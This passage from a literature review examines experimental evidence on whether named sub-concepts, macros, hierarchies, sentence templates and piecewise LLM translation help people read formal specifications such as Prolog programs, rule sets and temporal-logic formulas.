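Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, directly tested how named parts affect understanding, using short programs in the logic language Prolog. They define a program's comprehensibility as how accurately, on average, people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly. The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had all passed at least one Prolog course.

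Each student saw a family tree and four programs, which defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The programs called all four relations "p", so the students had to work out what it meant. They answered seven questions about each program, such as whether p was true of two particular people. Two of each student's programs included an auxiliary definition equivalent to "parent". Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" and ordinary first names, while others saw "q1" and "q2" in place of the words and two-letter codes in place of the names.

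Without the auxiliary definition, the program for great-grandparent has eight clauses. Each clause gives one way in which A can be a great-grandparent of D through two other people, B and C:

| Clause | A is B's … | B is C's … | C is D's … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | father | father | father |
| 2 | father | father | mother |
| 3 | father | mother | father |
| 4 | father | mother | mother |
| 5 | mother | father | father |
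| 6 | mother | father | mother |
| 7 | mother | mother | father |
| 8 | mother | mother | mother |

With the auxiliary definition, which the program calls "p1", three clauses are enough:

1. p(A, D) if p1(A, B) and p1(B, C) and p1(C, D)
2. p1(A, B) if father(A, B)
3. p1(A, B) if mother(A, B)

The number of clauses in the version without p1 doubles with each generation, so going back one more generation would take sixteen clauses. The version with p1 would still need only three. Muggleton and colleagues measure a program's length by counting every occurrence of a relation name or a variable. Counting their four programs this way gives:

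| Program | Clauses without p1 | Clauses with p1 | Length without p1 | Length with p1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 36 | 21 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 96 | 24 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 30 | 27 |

If the benefit depended on length, p1 should help most with great-grandparent and slightly hurt with grandfather. The definition did not improve scores in general. For great-grandparent, it raised them by an estimated 1.6 questions out of seven, but only among students who saw meaningless names and answered the questions before thinking of a name for p. Even this effect was marginal, because a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 9% of the time in a single comparison (p = 0.09), and the experiment allowed many comparisons. With only about ten students for each combination of conditions, the test could also easily have missed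 a moderate benefit.

An earlier account of the same experiment, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues' *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, also reports the effect of familiar words. Average scores were higher on all four programs when students saw "father" and "mother" instead of "q1" and "q2". The difference was significant for grandfather (p = 0.03) and marginally significant for great-grandparent (p = 0.069). For grandfather, the effect also depended on whether the program included p1.

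Every version called the auxiliary definition "p1", even when the rest of the program used ordinary words. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a separate definition with an uninformative label. No participant saw the three-clause program with "parent" in place of "p1", the version that should help most if the argument about chunks is right.

Expertise may also matter. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students who knew Prolog well, 13 answered every question correctly. Schmid and colleagues conclude that these students gained nothing from familiar words or the extra definition, but the test could not have shown a gain in accuracy for students who already had perfect scores.

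### Readers who could name the program

The clearest difference in the main experiment was between students who could say what a program meant and students who gave a wrong answer:

| Program | Students who named it correctly | Their average score (of 7) | Students who named it incorrectly | Their average score (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
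| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

All four differences were significant (p < 0.001). A plausible reason for the differences is that a student who recognises "grandparent" can answer from the family tree without going back to the clauses. In the pilot study, some students wrote names next to the relations before answering, although nobody had asked them to.

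But the students were not randomly assigned to know the right name, and those who were better at Prolog were probably better both at naming programs and at answering questions about them. Working through the questions may also have helped students name the programs, as Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge, because it can reveal what a program means.

Their experiment tested the effect of naming more directly by having some students suggest a name before the questions and others afterwards. Naming first did not generally improve scores. This is evidence against a simple benefit from looking for a name, but many students chose a wrong name, so having the right one could still help.

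A wrong name can lead readers to a wrong answer. Some students took the grandparent program to mean "grandfather". One question asked whether p was true of Mary and Jo, where Mary is the mother of Jo's father. A student who relied on the name "grandfather" would answer "no", but following the clauses gives "yes". To find out whether names cause understanding, researchers would have to give the correct name to a randomly chosen half of the readers.

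Ancestor was the hardest program, although it was one of the shortest. Its definition refers to itself: someone is your ancestor if they are your parent or a parent of one of your ancestors. The program's difficulty suggests that how its parts refer to each other can matter more than length. However, every student saw ancestor last, so tiredness may have contributed.

### A rule that students could use but not find

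Muggleton and colleagues' second experiment tested whether people benefit from reading a rule that a machine has learned. In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie defined ultra-strong machine learning as requiring a system to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who have only studied the training data.

The researchers disguised the grandparent problem as an invented branch of chemistry, so students could not rely on what they knew about families. A program called Metagol learned the rule from examples. Of 43 students, 22 first tried to find the rule from the same examples and took a seven-question test. They then read Metagol's rule and took a similar test. The other 21 did an unrelated task before reading the rule and taking the test.

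Only one student found the correct rule. The other 21 in that group averaged 1.76 out of seven before they read Metagol's rule and 5.24 afterwards (p < 0.001). Students who read the rule straight away averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

The improvement is large, but the low starting score exaggerates it. Five of the questions had two possible answers and two had four, so someone who guessed every time would average 3. The starting score of 1.76 suggests that many students chose "don't know". After reading the rule, the two groups averaged about 2.2 and 1.3 more correct answers than they would have by guessing.

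The rule also came in its four-clause form, without an auxiliary definition, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether dividing it into named parts would have helped. It does show that people can apply a written rule they could not have discovered, which supports formal specifications as explanations in general.

### Named concepts that slowed readers down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues compared named concepts with the same concepts written out in full. They used rule sets, in which each "if … then" rule applies on its own. This is a favourable format. In a 2016 study they cite, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people were faster and more accurate with rule sets than with lists whose rules have to be read in order.

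The rules concerned imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In one domain, they recommended food for different situations, and in the other, medicines for different symptoms. An invented example in the medical style shows the two formats:

| Format | Text |
|---|---|
| Named | "Weak" means feverish, or tired and dizzy. If weak and coughing, give antibiotics or vitamins. |
| Written out | If (feverish, or tired and dizzy) and coughing, give antibiotics or vitamins. |

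Participants had three tasks: predicting a recommendation from a list of observations, checking whether a suggested recommendation fitted the rules, and judging whether the answer would change if one observation changed. In the experiment on concepts, each rule set contained one, three or five concepts, either all named or all written out. Separate experiments varied the number of rules (two, five or ten), the length of the recommendations, and how often the relevant observations appeared in the rules.

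Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online, 150 for each combination of experiment and domain. Most of them failed the practice questions, which left 367 in the analysis. The average effects on response time, counting only correct answers, were:

| Change to the rule set | Medicines | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Concepts named instead of written out | +13.0 seconds | +7.9 seconds |
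| One more rule | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each recommendation | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more appearance of the relevant observations | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

Both effects of concepts were significant in both domains after correction for the number of tests. According to the published figures, the effects of rules and terms remained significant after this correction only for medicines, although the paper's text gives the domain as food. The effect of repeated observations was not significant in either domain. The general trends were similar across the three tasks.

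At these rates, going from one concept to five adds about 24 seconds, and going from two rules to ten adds about 9. But Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, a longer report on the same experiments, that they designed the questions so that readers needed every concept to reach the correct answer, to stop people from skimming. Readers could often skip an extra rule because it had nothing to do with the question. Part of the difference may therefore arise because people had to work through every concept but could ignore some of the rules.

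Comparing named with written-out concepts is fairer because the logic was the same. The researchers predicted that names would save time, but they made readers slower. The researchers suggest that readers may prefer to resolve everything in one long line, or that the separate definitions made the rules harder to scan. When concepts are written out, a reader who sees "coughing" among the observations can look for that word in the rules. With a named concept, the reader must first find "feverish" in a definition, remember that this makes the alien "weak", and then look for "weak" in the rules.

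None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Each extra concept lowered the estimated odds of a correct answer by about 4% in both domains. Writing the concepts out lowered the odds by about 22% for medicines and 16% for food (p = 0.09 and p = 0.22). In either domain, someone who is right 90% of the time with named concepts would be right about 88% of the time with written-out ones. This drop could be due to chance, but readers of the written-out rules may have been faster partly because they were less careful.

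The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this made the effects show up in how long people took rather than in how accurate they were. In their pilot studies, people working under a time limit made far more mistakes. An engineer who has to check hundreds of rules in a day might therefore make errors where these participants only took longer.

### Explanations that left players worse off

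The extra seconds matter little if the reader understands more. But Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) found in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* that an explanation can also reduce performance. They taught people to play a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which players claim territories on three islands. A player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

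A program called MIPlain had learned rules for positions that the first player can win in one, two or three moves. The rules use the concept of a pair, in which a player holds two of the three territories needed to win and the third is free. The researchers introduced this concept to all participants. Everyone took a test, trained on nine positions with the correct moves marked, and took a second test. During training, half also saw explanations of the moves in words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules.

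The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online whose first scores were close to the average, with 29 in each group:

| Position | Rule, in plain English | Result for people who saw explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the move that wins. | No better than the other group |
| Win in two moves | Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. | Better than the other group (p = 0.028) |
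| Win in three moves | Make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that once your opponent has blocked it, you can use the rule for two moves. | Worse after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues conclude that people who were given explanations of the three-move rule did worse than people who learned without explanations. They think people learned only part of the rule. Someone who remembers "make exactly one pair" but forgets the condition about the next move might choose a pair that doesn't lead to a win, and so do worse than if they had used their own judgement.

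The researchers propose two limits on useful explanations, which together form what they call a cognitive window. One limit concerns the size of the rule. They assume that people learn by searching through possible rules, and calculate how many rules a group can cope with:

**B = mⁿ × p^(n(1 + j))**

Here n is the largest number of clauses that everyone in the group can understand, m is the number of templates for a clause, p is the number of relations a clause can mention, and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. For this game, the researchers use four templates, two relations and at most two conditions, so each additional clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 32. They estimate from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that the online group could handle two clauses, which gives about 1,000 possible rules, and that a small group of university students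 could handle four, which gives about 1 million. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out, which gives about 34 billion.

The other limit is the effort of applying a rule. Ai and colleagues count the symbols a program processes when it runs the rule, and expect a benefit only if the count is lower than for a solution using just the basic rules of the game. For a win in one move, the learned rule and the basic solution take the same work. For a win in two moves, the player can count pairs instead of checking every reply the opponent could make.

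The results fit the general idea, but the numbers are less certain. The researchers estimated how many clauses people can handle from the same experiment they used to test that limit, and only one rule exceeded it. The formula also counts the rules a learner might search through, but the participants were given an explanation and did not have to discover the rule. An ordinary difficulty, such as remembering too many steps at once, could have produced the same result.

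The researchers found no consistent benefit or harm in three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses. They attributed this to familiarity with the game and the complexity of the explanations.

They suggest teaching a complex rule in small steps, starting with short sub-goals that are easy to carry out. This would be a form of decomposition, but they did not test it. The three-move rule already refers to the two-move rule, and that reference alone did not make the three-move rule useful. It might work better if people had to master the two-move rule before seeing it.

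### When a name saves work

An extra definition helped slightly in one experiment and slowed people down in another. These results seem to conflict partly because the experiments compared the definition with different alternatives. The great-grandparent program was long because it used a separate clause for every combination of fathers and mothers. With "or" inside a clause, as in Lage and colleagues' rule sets, a single clause would have been enough: A is B's father or mother, B is C's father or mother, and C is D's father or mother. By Muggleton and colleagues' measure, this clause has a length of 21, compared with 24 for the version with p1 and 96 for the eight clauses. Much of the text that p1 removed was therefore repetition that a better layout could also have removed.

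How often a name appears also matters. Suppose a passage of m symbols occurs k times in a specification. Writing it out each time takes km symbols. With a one-word name, the definition takes m + 1 symbols and the uses take k, so the name makes the text shorter only if

**km > m + 1 + k**

Naming a five-symbol passage that occurs twice reduces the total from ten symbols to eight, a small reduction for an extra definition. If the passage occurs ten times, naming it reduces the total from 50 symbols to 16. In the alien experiments, each name appeared only twice in the rules. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether names would work better if they appeared more often or referred to more familiar concepts.

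Readers may not need to look at a concept's definition if they already know the concept. Most people know what a parent is, so they wouldn't need to look up the word in a program, but they do need to look up "p1" or a newly defined concept about aliens. The concept of a pair in the island game was also new to the players, but they learned it before the explanations used it, and it saved them from thinking through their opponent's replies. The name was useful there because it replaced a search that was much longer than the definition.

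A specification of a neural network may need concepts that its readers don't yet have. For the braking controller, "spare distance" is close to an ordinary idea, so a reader could learn it in a minute. A name for one of the 34 neurons in Palumbo and colleagues' logic network would be harder to learn, because the neuron's rule doesn't match anything people already think about. Schmid and colleagues note that their students already knew all the family relations, and they hoped to study unfamiliar ones in future work.

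Names may also help more with validating a specification than with predicting behaviour, although none of these experiments tested that. In all of them, people had to apply a rule to particular cases, which usually means looking up the definition. To predict whether the braking controller will brake, a reader has to calculate the spare distance, whether or not it has a name. But a reader can judge whether "the spare distance must always stay above zero" is a sensible requirement without calculating anything.

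The same shortcut can hide a mistake in the definition. Suppose an engineer assumes that the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, when it can manage only 4, and defines the spare distance as d − v²/16 instead of d − v²/8. At a distance of 20 metres and a speed of 16 metres per second, the faulty definition gives 4 metres to spare, while the correct one shows that the car needs 12 metres more than it has. The requirement still reads sensibly, so a reader who trusts the name will approve it. Somebody has to check the definition at least once. An error there affects every rule that uses the name, so it does more damage than an error in a single written-out rule.

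## How modules, templates and piecewise translation affect the reading of long specifications

The programs and rule sets in those experiments fitted on a screen, but specifications of working software can be much longer. *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, by Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson, suggests that the rules for switching modes in an aircraft's flight management system might fill hundreds of pages of formal logic. Software engineers divide such documents into modules, write them using sentence templates, or arrange short formulas in levels. Researchers have tested some of these methods on readers, using requirements for aircraft, cars and robots, but none of the specifications described a neural network.

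### Macros in aerospace requirements

Zimmerman and colleagues studied specifications written as state machines, which list the states a system can be in and the conditions for moving between them. Their participants were 12 graduate students, six in computer science and six in aeronautics. In each of the experiment's six parts, participants saw two to four equivalent versions of a specification from an aerospace system and answered about a dozen questions. They had to find a condition in the text, work out what the system would do with a given input, or change the specification to add a new rule.

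One part of the study concerned macros, which are named intermediate concepts that stand for conditions. For the first two questions, participants could use the version with macros, the flat version with every condition written out, or both. Eleven of the 12 chose the flat version. When they ranked the two versions afterwards, only five found the macro version more readable, but 11 found it easier to edit.

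Participants said macros made complex logic more compact, but they had to turn a lot of pages to see how one input affected the system. Macros let an editor change a definition in one place, but a reader may have to look it up at every use. The result fits the experiments with alien rule sets, where named concepts slowed readers down. It also suggests that macros are more useful in a prescription, which engineers have to maintain, than in a description of a trained network, which a program can regenerate after every change.

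Earlier experiments by Finney and colleagues on the notation Z had similar results. As Zimmerman and colleagues summarise them, a few macros that don't refer to one another can help readers, but several nested ones may not. In Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's study, students of Z had no clear preference between versions of a library specification with and without named concepts. More of them favoured the version without names, but the strongest votes went to the version with names.

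Research on business-process diagrams offers an explanation for these mixed results. Stefan Zugal and colleagues describe two opposite effects of moving part of a diagram into a separate submodel. The submodel helps the reader by hiding details that many questions don't require. But if a question involves several submodels, the reader has to move between them and combine the information. Zimmerman's participants had to turn pages to answer a question of this second kind, "How does this input affect the system?"

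Software could remove some of this work. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest linking each macro to its definition or expanding it in place on the screen. They also consider banning nested macros, but they did not test any of these ideas.

The study was exploratory, with only 12 participants, and practice may have affected the results because the same people worked through one version after another. Practice effects can be large. When Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer showed students the same problem in three successive styles, the median time fell from 34 seconds to 18.5 and then to 14.5. But practice doesn't explain why 11 people chose the flat version, because they chose it at the start.

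### Hierarchies that readers liked and misread

A state machine can also have levels. In an example from Zimmerman and colleagues, traffic light states such as green, yellow and red are inside a larger state called "On". A single arrow from "On" to "Off", labelled "power off", replaces separate arrows from each inner state. This simplifies the diagram, but no arrow leads directly from "green" to "Off", so the reader has to remember that a rule for the outer state also applies to every state inside it.

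In a study by Zimmerman and colleagues, all 12 participants agreed that a hierarchical specification is easier to read than a flat one. Yet half of them unknowingly made errors with the hierarchical version that they did not make with the equivalent flat version. Zimmerman and colleagues do not list the errors, but they had expected confusion about transitions that the hierarchy leaves implicit.

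The result was similar for internal events, which are signals that one part of a state machine sends to trigger a change in another. Seven participants ranked the version with events as more readable, but 11 could not edit it correctly. People's opinions about a format are therefore weak evidence that they understand it.

Zimmerman and colleagues still consider hierarchies essential, because a flat specification may be readable with ten states but not with 10³⁰. They conclude that designers should carefully define what each hierarchy means. This is sensible, but a definition helps only readers who know it and remember to apply it.

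Another part of the experiment compared four ways of writing complicated conditions: English text, diagrams of logic gates, formulas, and AND/OR tables. An AND/OR table has one column for each combination of conditions that is enough to trigger a change. An invented rule for the braking controller would look like this:

| Brake if | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| distance is below 10 metres | true | any |
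| distance is below 25 metres | any | true |
| closing speed is above 5 metres per second | any | true |

The controller brakes if every entry in at least one column matches the situation. A reader can check one column at a time, and the table introduces no new names to look up. Nine of the 12 participants ranked the AND/OR table as the most readable format, and seven ranked the formula as the least readable. Participants answered most questions correctly in all four formats, so the study gives little evidence that tables made them more accurate. The main exception was a question that required editing the formula, which four people got wrong, mostly because their brackets didn't match.

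### Templates with a fixed formal meaning

Some engineers use property patterns, which are sentence templates with gaps, instead of writing formulas. For example, the template "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" applies at every moment. The engineer replaces R and S with conditions, and a program translates the sentence into logic. A long specification then becomes a list of sentences, and readers only have to learn each template once.

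Christoph Czepa and Uwe Zdun ran two controlled experiments with 216 participants in total, each of whom worked with either LTL, property patterns, or a query language for streams of events. People understood the patterns best and LTL worst. This is good evidence that a template is easier to read than the formula behind it, but a template can still mislead people in particular cases.

In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues looked for such cases in HanforPL, a set of templates for software requirements. Their participants were mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, many from the car industry. Each participant saw 17 templates, with four timing diagrams per template, and decided whether each diagram satisfied the requirement. The task is the same as judging whether a trace fits a formula, except that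 an English sentence replaces the formula. The analysis covers 36 people and excludes one who misunderstood the task.

The 26 participants with no training in HanforPL answered 75% of the 68 questions correctly, and the ten with some training answered 79% correctly, a difference that was not significant. Guessing would give 50%. Although the templates hide the symbols of logic, participants' scores correlated much more strongly with experience in formal logic (0.65) than with experience in requirements engineering (0.23, not significant).

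These averages are probably lower than they would be for everyday requirements, because Henkel and colleagues deliberately chose many difficult cases. For the simplest template, "it is always the case that R holds", participants were right 99% of the time. The main difficulties were these:

| Wording | Point in doubt | Formal answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| If R holds, then S holds as well | May S hold while R does not? | Yes | 64% |
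| If R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second | May S hold at the same moment as R? | Yes | 47% |
| … then S holds afterwards | Must S follow directly? | Yes | 42–53% |
| R holds after at most 2 seconds | Must R stay true from then on? | Yes | 53% |
| Once R becomes satisfied, … | Does it count if R is true from the start? | No | 11–17% |

A score near 50% suggests that people were guessing or that the wording supports two readings. The last row is worse because nearly everyone agreed on a meaning the formula doesn't have. Participants seem to have assumed that R had become true just before the diagram began. This is reasonable for a physical machine, which was in some state before recording began, but the formal rule requires R to change from false to true within the recording.

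The result in the first row matters for explanations of networks. Suppose a program describes a controller with the sentence "If the obstacle is near, the brake is on as well". If readers made the same mistake as often as Henkel's participants, about a third of them would think the controller brakes only when the obstacle is near. Only one of the six participants with little or no training in logic answered the question in that row correctly.

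The phrase "holds after at most" has two formal meanings in HanforPL. In "R holds after at most 2 seconds", R has to stay true from then on. In "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second", S only has to be true for some stretch of time, however short. Participants were right about the second meaning in about 90% of cases. Henkel and colleagues traced the inconsistency to an oversight made when the language was extended. Although the formulas behind the templates are compositional, the meaning of the English phrase depends on the template, so a reader who applies the meaning from one of these templates to the other will misread it.

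The researchers propose adding words such as "immediately" and "persistently" to the templates. A badly worded template causes problems in every requirement that uses it, but its designers can correct them all by changing one sentence. The designers still have to check that the added words don't make the sentences clumsy.

### Hierarchical LTL

Templates work best for separate requirements. A robot's task often consists of many steps whose order matters, and a single LTL formula for such a task soon becomes long. *Decomposition-based Hierarchical Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a form of LTL with several levels. Formulas at the lowest level contain atomic predicates. Formulas at each higher level contain formulas from the level directly below in place of atomic predicates, and the top level has only one formula.

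Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of a robot that has to deliver item a first, and then items b and c in either order. In ordinary LTL, the task is:

**F(pick a ∧ F(place a ∧ F(pick b ∧ F place b) ∧ F(pick c ∧ F place c)))**

The hierarchical version has four short formulas:

- Top level: F(A ∧ F B ∧ F C)
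- A = F(pick a ∧ F place a)
- B = F(pick b ∧ F place b)
- C = F(pick c ∧ F place c)

Luo and colleagues compared the two forms on three warehouse tasks, measuring length by the number of operators. They also counted the nodes and edges of the automata, the diagrams that a planning program builds from the formulas:

| Task | Operators, flat | Operators, hierarchical | Automaton, flat | Automata, hierarchical (total) |
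|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 35 | 387 nodes, 13,862 edges | 33 nodes, 45 edges |
| 2 | 45 | 19 | 12 nodes, 63 edges | 20 nodes, 28 edges |
| 3 | 35 | 27 | 113 nodes, 1,891 edges | 35 nodes, 101 edges |

A flat formula often has to state the required order separately for each pair of steps. With levels, one formula can put a whole group of steps before another. The main benefit is faster planning. On the first task, planning took about 19 seconds instead of 126, while the specification was only about a third shorter.

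Luo and colleagues call the hierarchical form more interpretable and cite earlier research suggesting that people prefer hierarchical tasks. Their experiments measured formulas, planning times and the resulting plans, but not how well people read the formulas.

### Whether people read the levels better

Luo and Liu did test readers. They recruited 25 people online who had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and introduced them to temporal logic. The specifications described how a robot arm should sort blocks. Participants saw four tasks in both forms, which made eight questions in mixed order. For each question, they chose which of four English instructions matched the specification. The analysis covers 20 people:

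| | Flat LTL | Hierarchical LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.0% | 86.3% |
| Average time per question | 78.3 seconds | 47.1 seconds |

This is the most favourable result so far for dividing a temporal-logic specification. Participants were both faster and more accurate with the hierarchical form. In a separate set of questions, they preferred it 72.9% of the time. The exception was a task with only two simple rules about order, where the flat formula was short enough not to need dividing.

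Several features of the study make the size of the benefit uncertain. It used only four tasks. Luo and Liu also excluded five people who answered too few of these questions correctly, so the results describe readers who could already cope with the logic. Participants only had to recognise the right instruction among four and did not have to work out what else the specification permits, which was the difficulty in the STL experiments.

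A more serious problem is that the two versions did not mean the same thing. Luo and Liu acknowledge this and explain that exact equivalence is hard to achieve. In one of the study's tasks, the flat formula includes clauses such as "do not pick up the diamond until the circle is in place", which the hierarchical version omits. Some of the advantage may therefore come from leaving out constraints rather than from dividing the formula.

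The difference also appears in the delivery example. In hierarchical LTL, the name of a lower formula is true only at the moment its sub-task is completed, so the top formula controls the order in which the robot finishes the deliveries, but not when it starts them. A robot that can carry several items may therefore pick up b before it has delivered a, which the flat formula forbids.

Readers who know ordinary LTL could easily make a different mistake. They might treat A, B and C as abbreviations and replace them with their definitions. This gives a formula that puts no restriction on the order, because "eventually, A is still to come and so are B and C" can be true at the very first step. The three readings give different verdicts:

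| What the robot does | Flat formula | Hierarchical version | Names replaced by definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers a, then picks up and delivers b and c | true | true | true |
| Picks up b, delivers a, delivers b, then picks up and delivers c | false | true | true |
| Delivers b and c, then a | false | false | true |

Luo and Liu warn against reading the levels by substitution. Readers therefore cannot safely replace a composite formula with its definition, as they could with the usual kind of named intermediate concept. A reader who thinks of A as "deliver item a" will probably guess the right order, but one who checks the definition carefully and applies the ordinary rules of LTL will not. Zimmerman's participants likewise preferred a hierarchy whose rules some of them misapplied. Luo and Liu's questions did not test whether readers knew that b could be picked up early.

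### Pairing phrases with parts of a formula

Piecewise translation matches each part of a formula to a phrase in ordinary language and leaves the formula unchanged, whereas the methods so far reorganise the specification itself. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool of this kind for people turning English requirements into LTL.

The user enters a sentence, such as a rule that grant 0 and grant 1 "do not hold at the same time" until this is allowed. A language model returns a formula and a list of sub-translations, each pairing a phrase with part of the formula. For example, it pairs "do not hold at the same time" with ¬(g0 ∧ g1). The tool queries the model several times and uses the agreement between the answers as a confidence score. It also offers alternatives for each pair. The user can change, delete or add pairs, and the model then translates the sentence again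 with the corrected list. This continues until the user approves the formula.

This form of decomposition should suit people who can judge a short phrase but would struggle to write a whole formula. nl2spec shows the whole formula and helps the user find the part that is wrong, whereas Fanoos changes the level of detail in an explanation.

Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for English sentences they expected to be difficult to translate, along with the correct formulas, and tested the tool on the resulting 36 examples. Using Codex, a language model from OpenAI, the tool translated 16 of them (44.4%) correctly on its first attempt. When the researchers added four of the experts' examples to the instructions, the figure rose to 58.3%, but those four were still in the test. The models date from 2022, and newer ones would probably do better.

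These figures measure translation accuracy, which is how often the formula matches what the expert meant. Measuring reader understanding would require a separate test of how often a person who sees a formula and its list of phrases can tell what the formula permits, or notices that it is wrong. When the first attempt fails for 20 out of 36 sentences, the method depends on users noticing those failures. A more accurate model would make fewer errors, but users might also look for them less carefully.

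Another experiment by Cosler and colleagues had no human participants. They took 11 sentences that Codex had translated correctly and another model, Bloom, had not, and gave Bloom the sub-translations from Codex. Bloom then translated four of the 11 correctly but still got the other seven wrong, which shows that good sub-translations can help a model but don't guarantee a correct translation.

Req2LTL (2025) continues along both lines, using a language model to break a requirement into a tree of smaller statements and then fixed rules to turn the tree into LTL. Its main results are about translation accuracy, whereas the timelines and explanations in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* are meant to help readers.

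The 2025 study by Halili, Spoletini and Grubb addresses reading more directly, because its students interpreted LTL formulas both with and without a language model's descriptions. That is the right comparison, but students may score better with a description either because it helped them understand the formula or because they ignored the formula and answered from the description. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by including some fluent but wrong descriptions and counting how often readers notice the errors.

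### Correct phrases and a wrong formula

A reader can approve every phrase in a translation and still misunderstand the whole formula, because the list of phrases may not show how the parts are nested. One of the examples that Cosler and colleagues give to the language model shows how this can happen. The sentence is "Every request r is eventually followed by a grant g", and its parts are:

| Phrase | Part of the formula |
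|---|---|
| Request r | r |
| grant g | g |
| every | G |
| eventually | F |
| followed by | → |

The example then gives the complete translation as G r → F g, without brackets. By the usual convention, G applies only to what comes directly after it, so the formula means:

**(G r) → F g: if there is a request at every step, there is eventually a grant.**

The English sentence means something else:

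**G(r → F g): at every step, if there is a request, there is a grant then or later.**

Cosler and colleagues write the requirement this second way elsewhere in their paper, so the missing brackets are presumably a slip. But a user who checked all five pairs would find nothing to correct, because the pairs fit both formulas.

Suppose a request occurs only at the first step and a grant never occurs. The second formula is false because the request is never granted, while the first is true because its condition, a request at every step, is not met. If r stands for "an obstacle is near" and g for "the car brakes", the first formula accepts a car that never brakes, as long as there is at least one step when no obstacle is near.

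Pairing longer phrases with longer parts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The other example given to the model correctly pairs "if a holds then c is true until b" with a → c U b. The complete translation then adds "globally" at the front and becomes G a → c U b, again without the necessary brackets. The error comes from joining two correct parts. Req2LTL's fixed rules should prevent such errors because the tree determines where the brackets go, but they can't help if the language model puts a phrase in the wrong place in the tree.

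Such mistakes are harder to recognise because brackets don't always change the meaning. Cosler and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with the sentence "a holds until b holds or always a holds", which could mean (a U b) ∨ G a or a U (b ∨ G a). These two formulas are true of the same traces, because if a holds up to some point and always holds from that point on, then a always holds. A user has no reason to worry about this ambiguity, whereas G r → F g looks simpler but is wrong.

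The tool lets a user add a pair with explicit brackets, but the user has to suspect a problem first. Showing the user the trace with one unanswered request would help more, because anyone who understands the English sentence can see that the trace violates it. The program that Prasad and colleagues built for choosing between LTL formulas could find this trace automatically if another attempt at the translation had included the brackets.
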